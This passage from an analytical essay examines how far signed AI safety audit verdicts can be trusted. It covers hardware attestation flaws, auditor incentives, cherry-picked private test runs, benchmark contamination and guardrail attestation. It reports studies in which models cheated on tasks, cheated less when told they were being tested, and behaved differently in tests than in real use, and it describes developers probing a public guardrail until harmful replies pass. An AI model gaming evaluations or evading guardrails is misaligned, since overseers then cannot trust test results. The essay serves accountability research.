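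When the flaw is in the silicon, there is no patched version to require. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* points out that Intel did not assign TEE.fail a vulnerability number, and that the weakness will last as long as the hardware. Intel could in principle revoke every affected processor, but every honest customer using one would lose attestation on the same day. Browser makers had a similar problem when they withdrew trust in Symantec's certificates, and they did it over more than a year so that websites could move to another CA. Owners of affected Intel servers have no repaired processor to move to yet.

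A custodian can partly guard against forged reports by resetting a processor on arrival. The reset gives the processor a new identifier, so a report forged with the old keys fails verification against the current endorsement. This does not help if the attacker still has the machine and can extract the new keys too.

The blockchain networks that depended on enclaves didn't wait for revocation before they stopped treating a valid report as sufficient. The same essay found that every network that published a response to the 2025 attacks either already restricted who could run a machine or introduced restrictions afterwards.

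### Withdrawing a verdict

An auditor can withdraw a verdict by changing one bit in its status list, which is faster than any chip maker can retire a processor. A customer who checked the verdict in March will not see a withdrawal made in September unless their software checks the list again. The software should also follow Jackson's rule and treat the verdict as invalid if it can't reach a current copy of the list.

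Readers also can't learn from one bit why a verdict was revoked. The company may have replaced the model, in which case the verdict was right about the old one. The auditor may have made a mistake, or someone may have signed the verdict with a stolen key. The W3C standard allows longer status codes with messages, and auditors should use them to give the reason and the date from which the verdict was unreliable.

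Financial auditors have stricter duties. US standards require an auditor to investigate if it learns of facts that existed when it signed and might have changed its opinion. If people are still relying on the opinion, the auditor must get the company to tell them. If the company refuses, the auditor must notify the regulator and the readers it knows of. A listed company then has four business days to announce that investors should not rely on the accounts.

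An opinion can also lose its value without being wrong. In April 2013 KPMG withdrew its opinions on the accounts of Herbalife and Skechers because the partner in charge had passed inside information to a friend, so KPMG had not been the independent auditor that readers relied on. KPMG had no reason to think the accounts were false, and another firm's new audit of Herbalife found no material errors.

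AI auditors could copy most of this in their contracts. The important clause would let the auditor tell readers directly that a safety verdict has been withdrawn, since the company will rarely want to announce it. The auditor would need to know who the readers are, and public status lists are designed not to record that. Large customers and insurers could register with the auditor.

### A verdict from March and a root broken in September

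Suppose an auditor signs a verdict in March, an insurer relies on it, and one of the roots of trust behind it fails in September. Whether the verdict can still be trusted depends mostly on when a forger could first have produced it.

The date written in the verdict doesn't prove when it was signed, because anyone with the key can write any date. In 2016 the CA WoSign was caught backdating certificates to get around a ban on an old hash function. Chrome's cut-off for Entrust therefore used the timestamps that log operators had put on each certificate, rather than the date Entrust had written in it.

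If the auditor can establish that a thief took its signing key on 1 September, a trusted timestamp from March shows that the thief did not forge the verdict, provided that the timestamping authority is sound. The thief did not have the key in March and cannot obtain a March timestamp now. A March entry in a public log shows the same thing. Without either, the insurer can't tell the verdict from one that the thief wrote last week.

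If the thief may have had the key since February, the March timestamp doesn't prove that the verdict is genuine, because the thief could have forged it by then. A log entry is somewhat better evidence, because the auditor could have seen it and had six months to object. But the Fina case shows that a lack of objections proves little if nobody was reading the log. The auditor can, however, check its files, confirm that it did the work, and sign the verdict again with a new key.

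Browser makers already consider whether the keys were secure when they decide which certificates to block. DigiCert's *Google Chrome Root Removal* explains that when Chrome retired three DigiCert roots on 1 July 2026, certificates issued before that date stayed valid until they expired. Nothing was wrong with the keys, so a cut-off date was safe. With eMudhra, anyone could have worked out the keys from the day the company made them, so the browsers could not rely on a cut-off date and blocked all its certificates.

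A compromised CA does the least harm to an old verdict, because the CA never held the auditor's private key. The auditor can ask another CA to certify the same public key, or read the key's fingerprint to the insurer over the phone. The insurer can then trust the March signature as much as before.

The chip maker's part of the evidence is the hardest to salvage. The processor keeps no record of what it signed, so nobody can use it to confirm the March report. If the flaw is in the silicon, it was already there in March, and a timestamp shows only that the report is older than the published attack. That still has some value for a report from early 2025, before the cheap attacks on server memory became public, because a company would have had to develop an attack itself to forge one. After October 2025 it could follow published instructions, so a timestamp from March 2026 does almost nothing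 to rule out forgery by a company that had the server to itself.

The best repair is to run the test again. If the company has kept the weights and the auditor has kept the questions, both can check their files against the hashes in the March record and repeat the test on a machine they trust more. It doesn't matter if the questions leaked over the summer, because a matching hash confirms that the weights haven't changed since March, before the model could have learned from the leak. But if the company might have read the questions before the original test, the auditor needs new ones. Auditors should require companies to keep the weights of every audited model for as long as anyone relies on the verdict, because an insurer can't check the report once the weights are deleted.

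### Detection, withdrawal and damage

The auditor's column below is partly a guess, because AI auditors have issued few signed verdicts so far.

| | Certificate authority | Chip maker | Auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can notice a false signature | The owner of the name, or anyone who reads the logs | Hardly anyone; the forged report looks genuine and the forger owns the chip | The auditor, if it sees the forged verdict |
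| Time to notice | Days (Symantec, 2015) to 18 months (Fina, eMudhra) | Unknown; possibly never | Unknown; months or years if the verdict is genuine but wrong |
| Time to withdraw it afterwards | Three hours to three days in browsers for eMudhra; three years for Symantec | The day of disclosure or about six weeks for Intel firmware, depending on the tables; until somebody replaces the chip for silicon | Minutes, but only for readers who check again |
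| Extent of the damage | Any name, in any software that trusts the CA and ignores the logs | Every report from the affected generation of processors | Every verdict signed with that key, or by that auditor if its judgement was at fault |
| What saves an old verdict | A new certificate for the same key | Repeating the test on other hardware | A timestamp from before the theft, or a new signature after checking the files |

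## Whether an auditor's reputation holds when the audited company pays

An auditor that discovers it signed a false verdict can withdraw it in minutes, but may lose a client by doing so. It faces the same conflict when deciding whether to sign. Defenders of the usual arrangement, in which the audited company chooses and pays its auditor, argue that an auditor's reputation is its main asset and that no single client is worth risking it. Whether they are right depends on a few quantities that a relying party can estimate at least roughly.

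### A condition for honesty

Suppose an auditor earns a profit of *π* every year, and a dollar next year is worth a fraction *δ* of a dollar today. If it stays honest, its business is worth *V* = *π* + *δπ* + *δ*²*π* + … = *π* / (1 − *δ*).

Now a client offers it an extra gain *b* for one false verdict. This needn't be a bribe, since a consulting contract would do. With probability *q*, somebody exposes the false verdict within the year and the auditor never works again. The two choices are worth:

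- Honest verdict: *π* + *δV*
- False verdict: *π* + *b* + (1 − *q*)*δV*

The auditor does at least as well by staying honest if

*b* ≤ *qδV* = *qδπ* / (1 − *δ*)

With a profit of $1 million a year and *δ* = 0.9, the auditor's business from next year onwards is worth $9 million today. The auditor refuses any offer up to $1.8 million if one false verdict in five is discovered (*q* = 0.2), and up to $9 million if all of them are (*q* = 1). An AI company whose product launch depends on a pass could easily pay $1.8 million.

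More often, the temptation is to keep a client who would leave after a fail. Say that client supplies a share *s* of the auditor's profit and the auditor couldn't replace it. An honest fail then costs the auditor a share *s* of its future business for certain, while a false pass costs it the whole of that business with probability *q*. The auditor stays honest only if *s* is no larger than *q*, however profitable or patient it is. A firm with 100 equal clients needs a 1% chance of exposure to keep it honest, and a firm with six needs almost 17%. (A large cloud company has thousands of customers, which is one reason its reputation for guarding its machines is worth something.)

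The model leaves out several things, most of which make reputation a weaker safeguard. The people who sign verdicts have different interests from their firm. Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $52 million in 2000. That was less than 1% of Andersen's revenue, but the account mattered far more to the careers of the partners who ran it. A false verdict can also take years to be exposed, by which time those partners may have retired, and exposure doesn't always put the firm out of business. If an auditor could not survive without a client, losing that client by telling the truth would hurt it about as much as being caught in a lie.

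### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required many polluting factories to hire private auditors, who measure emissions three times a year and report to the regulator. The system had several of the safeguards that people now propose for AI. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years and could strike off any that filed false reports, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. Even so, plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees ($480) on average for an audit. An audit in which the auditor took every measurement would have cost most of them about 40,000 rupees, so many auditors evidently skipped some of the measurements.

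Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe a two-year experiment with the regulator on 473 plants. About half, chosen at random, stayed in the old system. For the rest, the experiment made four changes:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
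3. Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, typically within two weeks.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat readings. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates in the air. Repeat readings showed that 59% did. Almost three quarters of the auditors' particulate readings fell just under the limit, where they would attract little attention. Across all pollutants, auditors recorded about 85% of readings as legal when about 56% were. The new arrangement reduced this gap from 29 percentage points to about five. The plants then cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants,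 which had the most to lose from an accurate report.

In the second year, fifteen audit firms worked under both systems at once. Duflo and colleagues compared each firm with itself and still found that it reported more pollution at plants the researchers had assigned to it than at plants that had hired it. A reader could not have told from the firm's name alone which of its reports to believe. A digital signature would not have helped, because the firm would have signed both kinds of report with the same key.

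The auditors in Gujarat had reputations to protect, but because the plants chose their auditors, an auditor gained by becoming known for leniency. The argument from reputation holds only if the people who read the verdicts decide which auditors prosper.

The four changes were introduced together, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that they depend on one another. An auditor could keep a higher fee without doing more work if nobody checked, and checks would achieve less if lenient auditors still got more customers. Non-experimental evidence suggests that paying for accuracy had some effect by itself. The result may not carry over to AI, partly because much of an AI audit is judgement, whereas a second team can measure a chimney again with the same instruments.

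### Credit ratings

Borrowers usually pay the agencies that rate their debt. In the years before the 2008 financial crisis, the agencies gave their top grade, AAA, to many securities built from risky American mortgages. When critics accused the agencies of being lax on purpose, they replied that they would never endanger their reputation that way.

Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet (2009), in *Rating the raters*, examined this answer with a more elaborate version of the model above. They found that reputation keeps an agency honest only if a large enough part of its income comes from something other than rating complex products. Once complex products bring in much of its income, there is always some chance that the agency is too lax, and it is certain to inflate its ratings when its reputation is good enough. Roughly, investors who think highly of an agency blame bad luck when a rating turns out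 wrong, so inflating ratings damages its reputation least when that reputation is best. This is a problem for anyone who plans to judge AI auditors by their track records.

Mathis and colleagues support their model by showing that the share of subprime mortgage securities rated AAA by the three main agencies rose over eight years, other things being equal. The rise would also fit agencies that were honestly wrong about house prices. Two studies from 2011 that Duflo and colleagues cite are harder to explain as honest error. Strobl and Xia compared ratings of the same companies by an agency that issuers paid and one that investors paid, and found that the ratings differed more where the issuer-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake. Griffin and Tang found that, within a single agency, the surveillance team, which did not set the original ratings, judged complex securities more accurately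 than the team that dealt with ratings business.

The strength of the incentive also changes over time. In *Ratings Quality Over the Business Cycle*, Bar-Isaac and Shapiro model a ratings agency whose reputation varies in value with fees, default rates and competition for analysts. Ratings tend to get worse in a boom, when fees are high, good analysts are scarce, and mistakes stay hidden because few borrowers default. The market for AI auditing in late 2026 looks a lot like such a boom.

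Audit verdicts can be too generous even if every auditor deserves its reputation for honesty. Suppose three honest auditors each have a 20% chance of wrongly passing an unsafe model, and their errors are independent. A company that hires all three and publishes only the best result will get an unsafe model passed about 49% of the time (1 − 0.8³).

Caring a lot about its reputation may also make an auditor less useful. A column on VoxEU, an economics site, argues that a credit rating agency can worry about its reputation without worrying about whether its ratings are reliable. An agency combines public information with its own private findings. If its analysts doubt a borrower that everyone else believes is sound, the agency may be tempted to go along with the public view, because being wrong alone is more embarrassing than being wrong with everyone else. An auditor that finds something alarming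 in a widely admired AI model would be in the same position.

### The PIP breast implants

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) needed a European safety mark for its breast implants and hired TÜV Rheinland, a German testing company, to certify its quality system. From October 2002, PIP filled many of the implants with an unapproved silicone gel. TÜV Rheinland went on auditing PIP and renewing its certificates until French health inspectors found the gel in March 2010. DW's *European court rules women have little chance of compensation* (2017) reports that about 300,000 women in 65 countries were affected.

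There is no sign that anyone bribed the certifier, but the condition for honesty still applies because *b* can also be the money an auditor saves by inspecting less carefully. According to the Cour de cassation (2023), France's highest civil court, in 2004 PIP made about 20,000 implants but bought none of the approved gel. It deleted its purchases of unapproved gel from its database but never falsified the records for the approved gel, and the certifier's auditors had inspected the purchasing department. PIP's staff hid the unapproved gel only when they knew an audit was coming, so a surprise visit would have exposed them.

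The courts disagree about whether the certifier should have done more. The EU's top court ruled in 2017 that certifiers had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or read a manufacturer's business records, but had to act on signs that something was wrong. TÜV Rheinland's *PIP breast implants* (2023) cites more than 240 German decisions in the company's favour, and others in Belgium, Italy and Spain. The company says it was hired to certify PIP's quality system and never tested the implants. In a separate statement, it says the French criminal courts found it to be a victim of PIP's fraud.

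French civil judges have been less sympathetic. The Aix-en-Provence appeal court's *Confirmation des jugements du tribunal de commerce de Toulon* (2021) announced provisional payments of €3,000 each to 13,456 women, about €40 million in total. Two years later the Cour de cassation upheld the finding that TÜV Rheinland had not been vigilant enough, but it sent the question of damages to another court because the Aix judges had held the certifier responsible for implants from 2001, before the fraud began.

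Two facts about this case matter for AI auditors. First, the fraud went undiscovered for over seven years. In the worked example, exposure after seven years instead of one would lower the auditor's limit from $1.8 million to about $0.96 million. Second, TÜV Rheinland is still a major certifier despite the exposure, and an auditor that expects to survive a scandal has less reason to prevent one.

Legal liability can make up some of the difference. The law firm CMS warns certifiers in *French PIP/TÜV decision* that a manufacturer's fraud may not excuse them if a thorough inspection would have discovered it, and that distributors may be able to sue as well as patients. If the auditor in the example also had to pay $40 million when exposed, its limit would rise from $1.8 million to $9 million. It would need insurance to pay that much, which would give the insurer a reason to monitor its work.

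### The Delve dispute

A current dispute concerns SOC 2, a security examination performed by accountants. The AICPA is building its assurance of AI agents on it. In March 2026 the pseudonymous deepdelver, in *Delve* (2026), accused Delve, a start-up that automates compliance work, of faking evidence and sending clients to "certification mills" that approved whatever they received. If the accusation is accurate, hundreds of companies may be relying on reports that don't reflect real security controls, according to IANS Research's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026).

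Delve denies it, saying that it supplies standard templates and that independent auditors are responsible for the final opinions. According to The Tech (2026), MIT's student newspaper, Delve's founders called the accusations a "coordinated smear campaign" that relied on fabricated claims and selected screenshots. One of them, Kocalar, separately played down the company's removal from the start-up investor Y Combinator as "parting ways". The accusations come from an anonymous author and should not count as evidence that anybody faked a report.

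Neither side disputes that the market has a weakness, because few clients want an auditor who takes longer and finds more problems. A company usually buys a SOC 2 report because its customers demand one before signing a contract. It wants the report quickly and cheaply, and many customers only check that the report exists.

The accounting profession has responded with more oversight of auditors. Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* describes new guidance for peer reviewers, the accountants who inspect other firms' work, as firms take on more SOC 2 examinations. CertPro, a compliance company, reports that the AICPA planned to widen its oversight of peer reviews from June 2026. These steps are sensible, and they come before the full launch of the AI version of the examination, which the Journal of Accountancy expects in early 2027.

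### Where reputation works

Some economists think the case against issuer-paid ratings is overstated. In the model in Cole and Cooley's *Rating Agencies* (2014), reputation leads agencies to give sound ratings even though issuers pay. Some distortion remains because issuers can withhold ratings they dislike. Cole and Cooley blame bad ratings more on regulators, who tied banks' capital requirements to ratings, than on who pays.

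That conflicts less with the other evidence than it appears to, because an issuer's interest in credibility depends on why it needs a rating. If investors use the rating to decide what to buy, the issuer wants a credible agency, because a rating nobody believes is useless to it. If a regulation requires a rating, the issuer needs one whether or not anybody believes it. The Gujarat plants had to file audits by law, and the regulator barely read them because it assumed they were wrong, so nobody in that market was paying for accuracy.

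Exposure can also destroy an auditor, and every large accounting firm knows that Arthur Andersen did not survive the Enron scandal. Since then, US regulators have inspected the auditors of listed companies. The Journal of Accountancy reports that inspectors found significantly fewer cases of firms giving opinions without enough evidence in their 2025 inspections than in their 2024 inspections. Either better auditing or more lenient inspections could explain the drop.

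Reputation therefore works best when an auditor has many clients of similar size, its mistakes come to light soon and can be traced to it, and its readers would reject a verdict from a firm they didn't trust. An accounting firm that audits hundreds of ordinary companies comes fairly close to meeting these conditions.

### Frontier AI auditors and the remedies

An auditor of frontier AI companies is in a much weaker position. Only about half a dozen companies need the most demanding audits, so a specialist who worked for all of them would still earn around a sixth of its income from each. The chance of exposure is probably well below a sixth, since an error in an AI verdict may never be discovered. If so, the condition *s* ≤ *q* fails, and reputation alone would not keep such an auditor honest. A large accounting firm depends less on any one AI company, but it has no record in AI to lose,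 and a bad AI audit might do little harm to its main business.

A non-profit auditor that takes no fees from AI companies can still have a conflict of interest, because it needs early models, internal documents and staff interviews, and the company decides whether to offer them again next year. An auditor that loses access has little to publish and may find it harder to attract donors and researchers. A law or contract could remove this conflict by guaranteeing access for the next audit before the current one begins, but paying auditors from a central fund would not.

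Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors disclose their financial relationships and use standard terms of engagement, which would make it harder for companies to shop for a favourable auditor. People moving between AI companies and auditors, in either direction, would have to wait out a cooling-off period. Companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers would fund independent checks on audit quality. The table below lists these protections alongside the measures from Gujarat and the other cases.

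| Remedy | What it changes | Difficulty in AI auditing |
|---|---|---|
| An outside body assigns the auditor and pays it from a pool | The company can no longer reward leniency with fees | Few qualified auditors to choose from; somebody needs the power to assign them |
| A second team repeats a random share of audits | False verdicts come to light sooner and more often | The second team needs the same access as the first |
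| Pay for accuracy | The auditor gains by being right | Needs an agreed right answer |
| Liability to people who rely on the verdict | Exposure costs more | Small auditors can't pay; some may refuse risky work |
| Standard terms, and registration of every audit | Companies can't hide the verdicts they dislike | All the companies have to take part |
| Cooling-off periods | The auditor's staff can't expect a job as a reward | Specialists are scarce, and many have worked at the companies |
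| Disclosure of fees | Readers can estimate the client's share of the auditor's income | Leaves the incentive in place |

Random re-checks look like the best place to start. If a second team always caught a false verdict and that ended the auditor's business, a firm with six equal clients would need re-checks on about 17% of its audits, slightly fewer than the 20% in Gujarat. If the second team caught only half of the false verdicts, it would have to repeat a third of the audits. Repeating whole audits would be expensive, at $1 million or more each for moderate assurance, but repeating only the tests would cost much less. If the company keeps the audited weights, the second team could run the same questions again within days. Re-checking the auditor's reading of the results, and its view of whether the company's managers took safety seriously, would still take experienced people weeks of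 work.

Central payment and random assignment would do more to reduce the underlying conflict of interest, but someone with authority has to impose them. In Gujarat the state regulator did so, but the White House accord gives nobody that role. Without waiting for a law, large customers and insurers could refuse verdicts from any auditor that earns more than a stated share of its income from the audited company, and could pay into a fund for re-checks. An insurer that covers losses from AI has a reason to do this, because it pays when a false verdict leads to a loss.

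## What a genuine signature leaves unproven

A safety verdict can mislead even when every signature on it is genuine, an insurer has found an auditor who doesn't depend on the company's fees, and no key, chip or certificate authority has failed. A signature is stronger evidence of who issued the verdict and what was run than of which model is deployed or what the result means. Even an accurate record of what was run can leave out the runs that went badly.

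On 27 August 2025, Nikon released firmware for its Z6III camera with a service that signs photos using C2PA's content credentials and, according to Nikon (2025), "increases the credibility of images". heise online's *Nikon struggles with security problems in photo authentication* reports that about a week later the photographer Adam Horshack found that the camera's multiple-exposure mode, which combines several shots into one, would also sign a picture from another camera. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can't Fully Solve the Z6 III's C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) reports that he then converted an AI-generated picture of a pug flying an airliner into Nikon's own file format, passed it through the same mode, and got a valid signature on it.

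The signature established only that a genuine Nikon camera had signed that exact file. This was true, since nobody had stolen a key, but readers would also have concluded that the camera had photographed a real scene.

Nikon suspended the service and invalidated every certificate it had issued, so honest photographers lost their credentials too. Cameras that stayed disconnected from Nikon's cloud could still sign new pictures. The usual verification tools also accepted Horshack's images because they didn't check for revoked certificates by default.

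### Weak and leaked tests

An enclave will run a bad test exactly as written, so a genuine signature doesn't show that the test was good. If the test contains only direct requests for a nerve-agent recipe, a model can score 100% and still help a user who splits the recipe into ten innocent-looking questions. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a template for reporting on AI tests, calls for a statement of exactly what a test measures and what claim about the model it is supposed to support. A relying party should check both before looking at the score.

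The test questions may also have been in the model's training data. Trask and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which such contamination inflated scores, more so in larger models. An enclave can't undo a leak that happened before the auditor encrypted the questions, or stop a company from training on close imitations of them. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) describes developers who choose training examples that closely resemble a benchmark, with much the same effect as memorising it.

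The same paper describes the case of FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics benchmark that OpenAI used to advertise its o3 model at the end of 2024. OpenAI had paid for the benchmark's creation and agreed with its makers to keep the partnership secret until o3 came out. It promised only verbally not to train on the questions. OpenAI may well have kept that promise, but readers could not have learned from a signature on the score that it had paid for the test.

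### Choosing among private runs

Suppose a test consists of 100 dangerous requests, and a model passes if it gives no more than two harmful replies. Because the model being tested picks its words partly at random, it has a 5% chance of replying harmfully to each request. It averages five harmful replies per run, but will still pass about 12% of the time by luck.

If the company runs the test five times in private, the chance of at least one pass is 47%. With ten runs it is 72%, and with 20 it is 92%. The company then publishes the attestation report from the run that passed. The report is accurate about that run, and neither the hardware nor the auditor has produced a false record.

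*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) documents a similar practice on Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks models by asking users which of two answers they prefer. The site let a few companies test several models privately and publish only the score of the version they preferred. Meta, Google and Amazon benefited most. In a simulation, testing ten variants raised the best score by about 100 points. The researchers also found on the real site that entering several variants could improve a company's ranking even when the variants were identical.

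A company can also pick a different model for each test. According to *The Benchmark Trap*, Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, said that the results for Llama 4 "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. Attestation would have exposed this, because reports on different models contain different hashes, but it would not have exposed ten runs of one model.

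Some evidence suggests that the overall effect is small. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compared estimates of models' abilities from benchmarks that leading AI companies publicize with estimates from benchmarks they don't. It found no statistically significant sign that developers optimised for the first group or reported scores strategically. This is more reassuring about general rankings than about a pass mark, where one lucky run could pass a model that would otherwise miss by two replies.

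### Registering runs in advance

Advance registration limits selective reporting by making missing results easy to notice. Before the first run, the auditor publishes a signed entry in a transparency log with the pass mark, the number of runs, a rule for runs that crash, and the hashes of the model and the test.

With one registered run, the model in the example still has a 12% chance of passing. The auditor could instead require ten runs and apply the same standard to the total, allowing no more than 20 harmful replies to 1,000 requests. Repeating a test helps a bad model only if someone can choose which run counts. Here all ten count, and the model's chance of passing falls below one in 100,000.

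The rule for crashes matters because a company could otherwise stop any run that was going badly. In the *Attestable Audits* protocol, the enclave publishes its own result, but Schnabl and colleagues exclude denial-of-service attacks from their threat model, so an operator who expected a bad result could cut the connection and start again. *Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery* (2026), a protocol for auditing AI research agents, addresses this by counting every audit that starts, including incomplete ones, against a fixed error budget. For example, an auditor might accept a 5% overall risk of a false pass and divide it equally among five attempts. A bad model would then have only a 1% chance of passing each attempt, and the operator would not get that 1% back by abandoning one.

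Software can enforce much of the plan. *EnvOS* (2026), a test of agents that operate computers, fixed its tasks, budgets and statistical analysis before the first run. It also hashed the contents of 29 file paths, and its test program rejects a run if those files have changed. The researchers may replace a run that the model's provider rejects, up to a set limit, but a run that uses up its allowed actions counts as a failure. However, the plan records the requested model's name and not a hash of its weights, so a provider could change the model behind the name.

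Registration covers only the official runs. With a public benchmark, a company can practise on its own computers for months and register when it is ready. Any tailoring to the questions will carry over to the registered run, although lucky scores won't. Secret questions protect better against this, and they also let the auditor count the attempts. In the Cambridge protocol, each new enclave has a new key, so the auditor has to encrypt the test again for every run.

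### Models that suspect a test

An enclave can hide the questions from the company but not from the model, which has to read them and may guess their purpose. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of runs of one test, the model considered whether it was in an evaluation. This doesn't show that the model behaved differently as a result.

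Anthropic used an automated investigator to examine its models' internal states in audit transcripts, and a judge to score how far awareness of being tested had shaped each model's behaviour. In 43% of the transcripts for Mythos 5.2, the score was high enough to link that awareness to a concrete choice, compared with 32% to 36% for three other recent Claude models. In the post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) cites these figures and criticises Anthropic for giving neither the size nor the direction of the effect. Without those, readers can't tell whether to adjust the safety results up or down.

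Claude Fable 5.2 may cheat less when told it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave the model a task designed to tempt it into cheating, and it cheated in 34% of runs. When peralice added one line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The earlier Fable 5.1 hardly changed, going from 57% to 53%. The experiment took a couple of days, and peralice calls the results very tentative.

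In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026) found the opposite pattern when they compared six models' decisions in safety tests with similar decisions in real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model it was being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling it the evaluation's true purpose shifted the results substantially, and telling it a false purpose shifted them substantially in the opposite direction. The gap between tests and real use was largest for the models that most often guessed the purpose wrongly.

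A signed score could therefore be too high or too low, and checking a hash would not reveal the error, because the same weights produce both kinds of behaviour. The best check is probably the comparison OpenAI made, but it requires records of real use, which the company holds. An auditor would have to obtain those records and decide whether they were complete.

### Changes after the audit

Loosening a filter or adding a tool does not change the hash of a model's weights, as Brundage and colleagues warn, but some other changes do.

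| Change since the audit | Does a hash of the weights catch it? | What else the relying party needs |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning (further training) that alters the weights | Yes | A new test, to learn whether the change matters |
| A quantised copy | Yes, because the copy has a different hash | An attestation that links the copy to the original, and a test of the copy |
| An adapter, a small file of extra weights used with the original | Only if the hash covers the adapter too | One hash for both files |
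| A new system prompt | No | A hash of the prompt in each report |
| New tools, such as a web browser | No | A measurement of the program that connects the tools |
| A looser safety filter | No | A measurement of the filter and its settings |

The hash of a model's weights is a poor guide to which changes matter. A tiny adjustment to one weight among billions changes the hash but probably nothing else. Adding a line to the system prompt that tells the model never to refuse could invalidate all of the auditor's findings without changing the hash.

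Newer designs cover more of the system. In *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026), one hash covers both the base model and its adapter. The enclave computes this hash at start-up and reuses it in later reports. A separate attestation ties each output to that model, the inputs and a fixed system prompt. A customer could then notice a changed prompt if the auditor had published the hash of the one it tested. Tools are harder to cover, because an agent with a web browser depends on pages that change every day and that nobody can hash in advance.

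All this assumes that the report comes from the machine that is answering the customer, which a relay attack can make false.

### Proof-of-Guardrail

If an auditor can't keep up with every change to an agent, a developer could instead prove that a fixed safety filter checks whatever the agent produces. This is the idea behind Proof-of-Guardrail, a system Jin and colleagues built on AWS enclaves.

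The enclave starts with a public program that contains the guardrail's code and settings, and the hardware measures this program. The developer then loads a private agent. The hardware doesn't measure the agent, and the developer never has to reveal its prompts. Every request and reply goes through the public program, which obtains an attestation report containing a hash of the request and reply. A user's software can check the report in about five milliseconds.

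The enclave added 34% to reply times on average. It also needed a machine that cost $0.192 an hour, over 18 times as much as the small one that would have been enough without it, mainly because the enclave has to keep its whole software environment in memory. Jin and colleagues consider the delay acceptable for a chatbot and think developers in markets with little trust may find the cost worthwhile.

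In Jin and colleagues' experiments, the language model behind the agent and the one that judged whether content was safe both ran on outside services, so the attestation didn't show which model had replied. The researchers say the program can check that it has reached the genuine service, but they leave users to decide whether to trust that service.

They also warn that a developer can attest a guardrail and still defeat it. Because the guardrail is public, a dishonest developer can test replies against it in private until harmful ones get through. Their example is a financial news agent that gives users false advice and presents a valid proof with every message. An agent that could run commands inside the enclave might bypass the guardrail altogether, so they suggest accepting only agents that consist of prompts, with no executable code.

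The guardrails also made many mistakes when no one was attacking them. About 41% of the content that the safety filter flagged as unsafe was safe, and the fact-checking guardrail missed 19% of the false claims. A secret guardrail would be harder for attackers to practise against, but users couldn't read its code and would need an auditor to vouch for it.

### A signed record of an agent's actions

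Other verdicts concern what an agent did, such as whether it deleted a file only after a manager approved it. Agents can keep signed records of their actions, what authorized each one and the outcome. Sokolov tried to link such a record to evidence about the machine that produced it.

The experiment used a software imitation of a Trusted Platform Module (TPM). Its registers held measurements of a simulated start-up, and one held a value standing in for the model's hash. The program combined a hash of the recorded outcome with a fresh nonce, and the imitation TPM signed the result together with the register values. Sokolov then tried four cases.

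| Case | Result |
|---|---|
| Expected measurements and a fresh nonce | Attested |
| A different value in the model's register | Contested: the signature is valid but the measurement is wrong |
| An old report in reply to a new nonce | Expired |
| A forged outcome presented with a genuine report | Rejected |

In the second case, which is the most useful, an agent's record shows a properly authorised action, but the platform's evidence shows that the wrong model was running. A reader who saw only the record would have no reason to suspect this.

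Sokolov states that this is a demonstration of a protocol, not a guarantee from real hardware. Everything ran on one workstation, the agent's record was artificial, no actual model was measured, and a simple program stood in for a full verifier. The forgery in the fourth case was also made after signing. If the agent's software had recorded a false outcome at the start, the TPM would still have signed its hash.

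### The narrower purpose of attestation

Defenders of attestation can fairly reply that nobody designed it to settle these questions, so leaving them open isn't a defect. Bicakci calls attestation "a powerful but narrowly defined guarantee".

Within those limits, attestation stops some very easy frauds. Without it, a company can invent a score, test a strong model and sell a weaker one under the same name, or advertise a guardrail that it never switched on. If the hardware is sound, customers who check the reports will catch all three. The remaining ways to cheat generally take more work, such as finding replies that get past a guardrail or training a model on imitations of a secret test. Private reruns are the main exception. They take little more than computing time, which is a good reason to make registration routine.

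Attestation also catches honest mistakes. Schnabl and colleagues point out that their system would stop a company from accidentally mixing up audit results or deploying the wrong version of a model.

The reply is weaker as a defence of how companies will use attestation, because a marketing department would have little reason to tell customers that proof of a guardrail isn't proof of safety. An auditor can make customers harder to mislead by signing a narrower statement. "This model is safe" invites the same mistake as Nikon's promise of more credible images. If the auditor instead signs "With this system prompt and no tools, this model gave 18 harmful replies to 1,000 requests, in the only ten runs we registered", a customer who plans to give the model a web browser can see that it hasn't been tested with one.

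## How a relying party can weigh the three roots

A customer who reads that a model gave 18 harmful replies to 1,000 requests still has to decide how far to believe it. That depends largely on how likely it is that an unsafe model would have come with the same signed verdict. The verdict is strong evidence if that probability is 2%, but weak evidence if it is 50%.

An unsafe model can get a pass because the test missed the problem, or because somebody produced a false verdict by defeating or misusing a root of trust. The method below estimates the chance of a false verdict, then combines it with the test's errors. The probabilities and sums of money are illustrative unless a named source gives them, because nobody has measured how often these roots fail in AI audits.

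### Chains and alternatives

Suppose a verdict depends on a chip maker, a certificate authority and an auditor, and each has a 95% chance of being sound. If the failure of any one would make the verdict worthless, the chances multiply:

0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.857

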